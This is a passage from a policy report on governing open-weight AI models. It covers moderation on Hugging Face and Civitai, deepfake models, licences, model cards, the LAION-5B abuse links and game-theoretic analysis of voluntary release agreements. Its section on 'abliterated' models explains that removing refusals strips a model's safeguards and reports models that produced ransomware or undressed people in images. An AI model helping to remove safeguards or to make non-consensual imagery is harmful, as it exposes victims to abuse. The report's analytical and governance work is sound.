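| A modifier uploads an altered version | The hosting site | Rename it, open a new account or go elsewhere |
| Someone uses the model on a website or a rented server | The company that runs the site or server | Run the model on their own hardware |
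| A site charges for models or images | The payment company | Find another processor or stop charging |
| Someone runs the model at home | Nobody | |

Hosting sites have more power over people who upload models than over people who download them. Partnership on AI points out that enforcement depends on user accounts, and a site can suspend an uploader's account but usually knows little about who downloaded the files.

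### How the sites made their rules

Hugging Face has over 3 million models and 18 million users. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, and promised to keep it open to every model builder. Nvidia profits when open models spread, so it has little commercial reason to be strict about what the site hosts, though it can easily afford more moderators.

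Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first big dispute. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, released it there as a chatbot that posted over 30,000 times, and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that the chief executive at first proposed keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the button that let visitors try it in a browser, but staff then decided to block it completely. Hugging Face introduced a general policy in August 2022 and revised it in June 2023 to list restricted content, including sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, malicious code, and anything that breaks an applicable licence.

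The site also offers an access gate, which lets an uploader require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. The developer can then turn people away and keep a record of who agreed to what, but cannot stop an approved user from passing the files on. The gate's value as a safeguard also depends on how careful the uploader is. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a gate on a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had deliberately removed the model's refusals.

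GitHub faced similar arguments in 2021, when it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Hackers were already exploiting those flaws. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and some were suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. Hosting sites now face the same problem with models that are good at hacking, although a model, unlike published code, can write new attacks.

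### Models with their refusals removed

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker. Abliteration removes a small part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request. In October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models advertised for attacks stayed up, including one whose creators said it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about the difference.

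The policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, but a model that never refuses is not necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Such models are useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial services refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that handing out finished versions to everyone is different.

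Woodward makes a good point, because a takedown is most likely to stop people who lack skill or patience. But if a rule depends on labels, uploaders will mostly respond by choosing blander ones. A better rule would be based on what the model can do, and would require an identity check for access to the most capable altered models.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1% of models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. A site with 3 million models could therefore cover nearly all use by reviewing the 30,000 or so most popular. This would work well for the powerful general models that modifiers start from, but it would miss harms that come from many little-used models, such as sexual deepfakes.

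### Deepfake models and the Civitai ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users gave this tag to models built to produce images of a particular real person. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each. Some of the people targeted were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face found that 96% depicted women.

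Most of these models are small add-on files that adapt a general image model to one person. Online tutorials describe making one from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Anyone with that equipment can replace a deleted file quickly. But only 2,804 accounts had posted all the celebrity models, and one had posted 975 of them, so banning the busiest accounts would have removed many of them with little effort.

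Hugging Face prohibited content that showed people without their consent, whereas Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader could stay within Civitai's rules by advertising such a model with innocent pictures. Hawkins and colleagues examined versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They classed about 18% of those on Civitai and about 4% of those on Hugging Face as deepfake models. The sites' rules may explain part of the gap, but the sites also attract different users, and on Civitai the researchers looked only at add-on files.

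Pressure from payment companies then brought changes that years of criticism had not. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor and said it would pause card payments from the 23rd, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe, so informal pressure was not the only cause. A competitor, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

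404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* revealed that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is only about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, though the episode is usually described as a failure. Some of the rest may have gone to sites that nobody has surveyed, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that people can keep using copies on their own machines or share them privately. Still, models shared in private channels will reach fewer people than models on a public leaderboard.

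Hugging Face responded slowly. *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, an article by the news site Transformer, reported that in June 2026 most of the uploaders Transformer had identified a year earlier still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

The same thing happened on GitHub in 2019 with DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people reverse-engineered the model and posted copies, which GitHub then removed. A takedown makes a model harder to find, and the host has to repeat it as copies appear.

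Payment companies are powerful because few businesses can survive without them, and they can act within days. They are also erratic, and they are accountable to nobody for their decisions about whom to serve. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* showed that Stripe had served Civitai for some time despite Stripe's own ban on adult content. A processor could also shut down a lawful site that it finds embarrassing. Payment companies would have little power over a site that gives models away and has other income, or over a developer such as Alibaba that can pay for its own hosting.

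### When the site runs the model itself

Hosting sites have much more control over models that run on their own servers. Hugging Face's "Spaces" are small applications that let visitors use a model in a browser. When a Space generates an image, the request and the image pass through the company's machines, so it could check both, as the developer of a closed model can.

Hugging Face mostly left safeguards to the people who build Spaces, the apps hosted on its site. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories in June 2026. They used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request. The researchers then gave the nine models behind the leading image-editing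 Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a one-line request to undress that person, and seven did so.

They also set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message. In a week these received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% of them (roughly 50) targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That is too confident, because users who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would inflate the count, and a few Spaces may not be typical. But even a much lower figure would be serious, and Hugging Face's policy forbids these uses.

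A letter of 30 July on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company what it was doing to protect women and children. A week later, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* described a prototype that had automatically found Spaces able to produce such images. Hugging Face could test Spaces before listing them and disable those that fail, without affecting the downloadable weights or inconveniencing researchers. Partnership on AI worries that reviewing uploads in advance could turn a host into a publisher, but that objection is weaker when the host also runs the program.

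Cloud companies have similar control over the largest models. Hardly anyone owns the equipment to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most users rent the equipment or buy access from a company that runs the model. A company that sells access can police its users much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out machines normally doesn't see what its customers run, and would have to intrude on all of them to find the few running a dangerous model. Customers can also move to a provider in another country. Cloud companies have no control over an image model that fits on a home computer.

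### Licences that forbid certain uses

A licence is distributed with the model, so in principle it applies to every later user. Under the OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, people lose permission to use a model if they use it for listed purposes, such as predicting criminality, setting insurance prices from predicted health, or making realistic images of people without saying the images are synthetic. Other developers write their own terms. Gorwa and Veale found that the licence for Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, forbade harming "minors and/or living beings in any way", and the licence for the Chinese model Baichuan 2 required users to obey Chinese law.

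The MIT and Apache licences, which come from ordinary software, have no such conditions. MIT lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Apache adds terms on patents and on marking changes, but it also allows use for any purpose. The omission is deliberate, because an open-source licence has to allow every field of use, so a developer that wants to prohibit weapons work has to give up the open-source label or put the prohibition in a separate document.

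Alibaba released Qwen under the Apache licence and put its usage policy in a separate document. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that this probably doesn't work. Apache grants broad rights without requiring users to accept any further terms, so it conflicts with a policy that takes some of those rights back. Qwen's model pages also don't mention the policy, so many users will never have seen it.

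Restrictive licences have legal problems too. They rest largely on copyright, which requires a human author, and nobody has settled whether weights produced by an automated training process qualify. A contract is the alternative, but American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. An access gate helps because the user has to click to agree, but someone who gets the files from a friend skips that step.

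Public examples of a developer suing over a forbidden use are hard to find. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, that somebody has to pay for the enforcement, and that strict licences may drive users to models with looser terms. The developer also has to discover the breach, which is unlikely when the model runs on a private machine.

In the best-documented case of enforcement, the hosting site Hugging Face removed a model in 2023 that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Gorwa and Veale found that staff justified the removal by citing a licence on underlying software that banned "religious and political activities". Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, and it remains unclear whether officials were behind the request. The site kept similar models of President Biden, as 404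 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A licence term meant to prevent harm can thus be used to suppress satire, especially when a site will enforce any licence an uploader chooses. Partnership on AI suggests that sites publish a list of licences whose terms are clear enough to act on, which would prevent the worst of this misuse.

Licences probably influence companies with lawyers and reputations, such as an insurer thinking of using a model to predict customers' health, but a blackmailer will ignore them.

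### Model cards

Most models come with a model card, a page describing what the model does, how well it performs and where it came from. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site. Cards are for people who want to use a model properly but could do harm through ignorance.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety terms drawn from a US government list of AI risks and recorded whether each gave a licence and an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do.

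| What the researchers looked for | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

How much a card covered depended on its developer. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety terms, while Qwen's used few. A model's popularity predicted almost nothing about its card's coverage, so heavy use evidently does not push developers to document risks better. Chae and colleagues also complain that many cards include a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. Few cards disclose whether developers trained a model on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where its refusal behaviour came from.

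The keyword counts show only whether a card mentions a subject. A card that mentioned biological weapons in one empty sentence could score the same as one that reported a careful experiment. The study therefore supports the claim that documentation is patchy, but it cannot show how much of that documentation is useful. It also provides no evidence that better cards reduce misuse, a question Chae and colleagues list for future work.

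One proposal is a standard safety card that records a model's ancestry, its safety training and how it behaved in realistic tests. The same proposal would rewrite the Apache licence for models and attach a use policy to it. The ancestry record is the most valuable part, because it would help warnings reach altered copies. However, people who modify models would write their own cards, and someone who has made a model for fraud will not describe it honestly. Hosting sites would therefore need to verify the most important entries themselves.

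### The LAION-5B dataset

The dataset LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, shows how these tools work together and what remains after they are used. It contains links to 5.85 billion web images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the most popular family of open-weight image models.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. Because he could not lawfully collect the images, he compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, searched for similar entries, and had child-protection organisations verify the matches. He found 3,226 suspected cases, about one link in 1.8 million, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. He was cautious about how much these images had affected the models.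 A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two to produce abuse images without having been trained on any. Partnership on AI therefore recommends keeping those two kinds of material apart in training data.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. On 30 August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups. LAION also gave existing users a way to clean their own copies, but it could not make them do so, and it could do nothing about models that developers had already trained.

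In April 2024, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human persuaded ten companies to adopt a set of "Safety by Design" principles. The ten included Stability AI, Civitai, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. They promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, test whether their models could produce it, host models responsibly and report on progress. Hugging Face was not among them, nor was Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5.

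Civitai's progress report is the best sign that the pledge had an effect. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images and removing five to ten models a month. The researchers found no models on either site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, although they judged models by their names and descriptions and would have missed a disguised one. Civitai could evidently enforce a clear rule when it wanted to, but during the same period it tolerated tens of thousands of deepfake models of adults, which the pledge did not cover. The figures on blocked uploads and removals are Civitai's own, and they do not measure how many of the blocked uploaders went elsewhere.

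Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, saying that it was retiring old research models. Other people who had copies uploaded the model to the site again. When Hawkins and colleagues checked around the start of 2025, people were downloading it from there more than 3 million times a month.

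## Why a developer would keep a promise nobody enforces

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment pays no fine. Hosting sites can delete its files, but they cannot make it test a model or wait before publishing one. It may still have reasons to keep its word. Economists who study cartels have worked out when rivals will keep a bargain that no court would uphold, and scholars of regulation have done the same for companies that behave well because they fear a law. Both arguments apply fairly well to open-weight models, though neither was made with them in mind. A harder problem is that many companies can publish powerful models, and a single release may undo the effect of all the others' restraint.

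### Dealing with the same rivals again

Suppose several developers agree to withhold the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability until outsiders have tested it. In each period, say a month, a developer either keeps the agreement or breaks it. If everyone keeps it, each developer gets a payoff *R* per period. A developer that breaks it while the others keep it gets a larger payoff, *T*, because it wins users from them. Once the others notice, they stop keeping it too, and from then on everyone gets a payoff *P*, which is lower than *R*.

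If the developers dealt with one another only once, breaking the agreement would pay. If they expect to go on dealing, the choice depends on how much they care about the future. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to a payoff one period away, compared with the same payoff now, and let *k* be the number of periods before the others notice a breach. A developer that always keeps the agreement gets a stream of payoffs worth

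*R* / (1 − *d*).

A developer that breaks it gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains per period from an unnoticed breach, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once somebody notices. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The developer has to be more patient when detection is slower. If the others notice after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5, and if they take four periods, it must be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5.

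*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same thresholds for two firms that keep their prices high without discussing it. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market instead of half, but the extra profit disappears once the rival can change its own price. The temptation to cheat on a safety agreement is much the same, although such an agreement may protect customers, whereas keeping prices high harms them.

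Ordinary interest rates hardly matter here. At 10% a year, *d* is above 0.99 per month, and an agreement could survive even if cheating went undetected for years. But *d* also has to reflect the chance that the developer runs out of money or a rival builds a lead nobody can close, since either would leave no later period worth waiting for. A developer that sees a 10% chance of this every month has a *d* of about 0.9. It would keep the agreement if the others needed six months to notice a breach, but not seven. A developer that expects somebody to gain such a lead this year has little reason to keep any promise.

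These numbers are only illustrations. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies a similar model to AI governance, acknowledges that nobody has measured the discount factor or the chance of detection in that field. The condition also shows only that an agreement could last. If each party expects the others to break it, breaking it is the sensible choice, and Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a particular industry will reach.

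### What rivals can see

Sharing information supports an agreement mainly by making *k* smaller. How small it can get depends on the promise.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | When they would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights | The files themselves | The same day |
| To publish a safety statement with each model | Whether there is a statement | On release |
| To filter dangerous material out of the training data | How the finished model performs | Weeks after release, if somebody tests it |
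| To test the model thoroughly before release | Whatever the developer reports | Possibly never |

A developer cannot secretly break a promise to withhold weights, because publishing them is a public act, but it can skip a promised test without outsiders noticing. Outsiders may later be able to find that a model is dangerous, as the American government's testers were with GLM-5.2 a month after its release, but they still won't know whether the developer ran the promised tests, or how well. The repeated-dealing argument is therefore stronger for promises about release than for promises about testing. A developer could make its testing promises easier to check by letting an outside tester confirm what it tested and when, even if the results stayed private. The confirmation has to come quickly, because even detailed information may not help sustain a bargain if it arrives after a long delay,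 as Ivaldi and colleagues note.

However, quick detection helps less when a developer releases model weights than when a firm cuts its price, because the firm can raise its price again but the developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have downloaded. The other parties to the agreement can still make the breach unprofitable afterwards, and knowing this may deter the developer.

Rivals may also mistake bad luck for cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market where each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm whose sales collapse cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have stayed away. If firms never retaliate, each will cheat and blame the market, but if they retaliate forever, one bad month ends cooperation for good. The best policy is to retaliate just long enough to make cheating unprofitable and then cooperate again. Even the harshest retaliation works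 only if *d* is at least 1/[2(1 − *m*)], where *m* is the chance of a bad month. With *m* at 20%, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, and with *m* above 50% no amount of patience is enough.

A safety agreement has the same weakness. When outsiders find an unexpected ability in a new model, its developer may have skipped the tests or run them honestly and missed something. If developers abandoned the agreement at the first such discovery, they would probably be abandoning it over an innocent mistake.

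Abandoning the agreement would also be a strange way to punish a member that broke it, because the public would suffer most if everyone began releasing dangerous models. Smaller penalties would be better. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without private ownership or state control. The lasting ones tended to have a clearly defined membership, monitors who answered to the members, cheap ways to settle disputes, and penalties that began small and grew with the offence. Agreements on open weights have a list of signers but almost none of these other features. The signers could first publish a finding that a member had broken its promise, then suspend it from joint work, and only after that consider abandoning the agreement.

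### More rivals and larger prizes

Agreements become harder to keep as the number of firms grows. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, *n* equal firms need a *d* of at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each firm in a larger group has a smaller share of the joint profit, so it gains more by taking the whole market. A developer that skips a safety test doesn't capture every customer, so these figures don't apply directly to safety agreements, but those agreements probably also become harder to keep as more developers join. Even for prices, the evidence is limited. In *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies and Olczak call it conventional wisdom that a few similar firms collude more easily, but find few clear regularities in the empirical literature.

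New entrants weaken a bargain because its members expect to lose their profits whether or not they keep to it. If there is an even chance in each period that a newcomer will compete the profits away, the threshold for two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Open-weight AI has many newcomers, including Thinking Machines and Amazon.

Sudden technical advances do similar damage, because a firm that gets far enough ahead no longer fears its rivals' retaliation. They also raise the immediate reward for cheating. If an exceptional model raises *T* from 5 to 9 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the others notice after one period, and from 0.84 to 0.93 when they take four. A developer is therefore most tempted to break its promise when it has just built the kind of model the promise was meant to cover.

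The time available to respond to a breach can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements between states on AI could be stable, partly because a state that detects a breach can leave at once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines when leaving would come too late. In his model, two countries pause the development of stronger AI but keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to reach the level at which the other stopped. In his main example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start of the pause and under six months two years later. Both countries would choose to cooperate for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

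Gan's inputs come from a hypothetical scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. But the same mechanism could affect an agreement among companies, whose computing power also keeps growing. Monitoring that was fast enough when they signed may be too slow two years later, which is a good reason to give the agreement a review date.

### The threat of law

A developer may also keep a promise because it expects a law to follow if too many developers break theirs. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known version of this argument. It recommends that a regulator begin with persuasion and move up a "pyramid" of penalties only if a company keeps refusing to comply. The book's example rises from a warning letter through civil fines and criminal prosecution to the suspension and finally the loss of a licence. The regulator should forgive a company that starts to cooperate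 again. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know the regulator can impose the heavier penalties.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. At the bottom, companies regulate themselves. If they exploit this freedom, the state can require them to write their own rules, which it approves and enforces. The top two levels are detailed government rules, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that if the state gives up the upper levels, self-regulation will weaken.

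The earlier condition shows why. Suppose a breach would both end the agreement and bring a burdensome law, so that *P* falls from 1 to −1. The fraction becomes 2/6, so the required *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.33 if the others notice after one period, and from 0.84 to 0.76 if they notice after four. A developer with a *d* of 0.8 and rivals that take four periods to notice would keep its promise while it expected the law and break it once the threat had gone.

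The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers, such as the power to take over a bank or close a television station, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns". But Braithwaite concedes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data cannot show whether the big guns achieved their goals better than other agencies did.

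European researchers call the same idea the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, asked whether voluntary environmental agreements by industry need a threat of government intervention to emerge and to work. The central condition in this literature is that companies must believe the threat, but that is evidently not sufficient. Meyer describes how the European Commission wanted the intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road, to regulate itself. The industry found the threat of legislation very credible, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the process, but self-regulation failed.

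An extreme threat may not be believable. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a regulator whose only weapon is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, and the station knows this. A threat to ban all open-weight models would have the same defect, because it would punish hospitals and researchers along with careless developers. A modest penalty for publishing a model without testing it would be easier to believe.

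A new law would burden even developers that had kept their promises, so each has some reason to let the others do the work of avoiding it. Ayres and Braithwaite expect trade associations to deal with such free riders, since the whole industry suffers if self-regulation fails. Open-weight developers have no association that includes both the leading Chinese companies and the American ones. The American coalition of July 2026 mostly worked to make restrictions less likely, which weakens the threat that self-regulation is supposed to depend on.

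The threat faded for American open-weight models in August, when the White House left them out of its review. If the theory is right, their developers should now do less voluntary testing than they would have done had the threat remained. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies announced stricter rules after their government proposed export restrictions, which also fits the theory, though the rules may have had other causes.

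The threat of a law can backfire with open weights. A developer that expects a ban next year has a reason to publish this year, because the law can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The threat works better if the law would take effect soon, or if it would also cover what the company does later, such as selling a hosted version of the model.

Companies behave well for reasons besides fear. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. The scandals seldom did serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about their reputations. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite also found profit-making nursing homes that made costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, because managers thought the law or the residents' welfare required them. Treating such people as likely cheats can destroy their goodwill.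 Some developers would keep their promises even without a threat of law, just as the student who withheld his copy of GPT-2 did so without facing any penalty.

Where a government is too weak to escalate, other organisations may do so instead. Braithwaite's later web page *Responsive Regulation*, which shares the book's title, adds a pyramid of "networked escalation" for poor countries that struggle to regulate powerful companies. Payment processors put this kind of pressure on Civitai when they forced it to change its rules, although nobody had planned it.

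### When everyone has to hold back

So far the question has been whether one developer will keep its word. Keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation requires every developer that has it to do so. If ten developers could publish such a model and each holds back with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold back is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Each developer is very reliable, but there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will not hold back. For the group to be as reliable as each member is now, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.995. If the same ten faced five separate decisions of this kind, there would be only about an 8% chance that they would all hold back every time.

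The problem remains even when every developer means well. Nobody who built a copy of GPT-2 was trying to cause harm, but the most confident group, the two graduates who published theirs, determined what the public could download.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how a harmful action can go ahead even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each will take it only if they think it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person makes an estimate that may be too high or too low. If the action is in fact harmful, it still goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. An auction has the same structure, since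 the bidder with the highest estimate wins and has often paid too much.

If each person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance of a mistaken action is then about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

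Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers imperfectly. In the model, developers care only about the common good, but companies also want customers. That gives them another reason to publish, so the model if anything understates how often harmful releases will happen. The model also treats developers' errors as independent, but developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same safety research, so they will often be right or wrong together. Finally, the value of a release in the model is the same whoever makes it, whereas a release after careful data filtering is safer than a careless one.

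Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share evidence, which may resolve the disagreement. They can also adjust for the curse privately, by asking what they should believe if everyone else had decided against acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not affect every group, since people who understand it can correct for it. But this would be hard for a company, which would have to discount its own judgement while its rivals were shipping products.

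A vote is simpler. If five developers had the error rate in the example and followed the majority, they would wrongly publish a harmful model about 3% of the time instead of 58%. The improvement depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent, because a vote does not help when most voters make the same mistake. Requiring every developer to agree before anyone publishes would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic one could block publication. Companies that held such a vote would also need advice on competition law.

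Scientists have kept a similar promise. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging, but the microbiologists belonged to one profession in one country, while most open-weight developers are companies in competing countries.

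The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They reply that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes the other side and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. This may apply when a company that sells closed models urges others not to publish weights. But Ellsberg's critics could answer him, and a country can recover from most unwelcome disclosures. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be severe and permanent,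 and few open-weight models have yet been shown to pose that risk.

### What a delay gains

A developer that cannot prevent a release may still postpone it, but the public benefits from the delay only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. If a developer waits six months and a rival releases an equal model after two, the delay protects the public for only two months. The developer loses users for the other four months without protecting anyone.

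Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 41 days after Z.ai published those of GLM-5.2, which is worse at hacking. If Z.ai had waited six months and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the public would have gained only 41 days before a model at least as good at hacking was released. When the rival's release date is uncertain, the average gain depends on how often new models arrive. If there is a 20% chance at the end of each month that a rival releases an equal model, a six-month delay gains about 3.7 months on average.

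Ten developers may be too many to assume, because few companies can train such models. With four instead of ten, the chance that all hold back rises from 60% to 81%. At least a dozen companies published large open-weight models or planned to in 2026, but only a few have models close to the most capable at any time, and just one or two may at first have a particular dangerous ability. That number grows as training a model of a given ability gets cheaper and companies that were a few months behind catch up. Restraint is therefore easier at first, when a delay is also most useful.

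Another reply is that developers do not choose independently. All ten would hold back 95% of the time if they always made the same choice, and only 50% of the time if their lapses never coincided. The 60% figure is therefore near the bottom of the possible range, and anything that makes their choices more alike, such as a shared test result or pressure from one government, should raise it.

But developers can also follow one another into a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. In the fullest analyses, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development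 were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

The researchers did not set out to test these patterns. They predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. The results are therefore more a reason for further experiments than firm evidence, and volunteers in a short game may not behave like company boards. Still, the results suggest that one visible release could make the next more likely, and that the developer most likely to break an agreement may be the one that has fallen behind.

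Linked choices also affect how much time a delay gains, because the rival may be learning from the developer that waits. The two-month calculation leaves this out by treating the rival's release date as fixed. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions, and the leader in his model stops developing, whereas a developer that only withholds weights keeps producing ideas that others can copy. But published weights are especially easy to learn from, since rivals can study them and build on them directly. Withholding them may slow the next release a little as well as postponing this one.

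Finally, even a short delay can help defenders. A two-month delay would have covered the American government's whole study of GLM-5.2 and left about a month to act on the results. There is little direct evidence of what defenders have achieved during such delays. The benefit also depends on whether the developer gives them monitored access to the model, because they learn almost nothing if it keeps the model to itself.

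A developer could also make its delay conditional, promising to withhold the weights for up to six months but to publish sooner if someone else releases an equal model. In the example, the public would still get two months of protection, and the developer would avoid four more months of delay that protect no one. An outside tester would have to decide when a rival's model was equal, because the developer would have an incentive to decide too early.

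## What voluntary schemes achieved in chemicals, gene synthesis and software security

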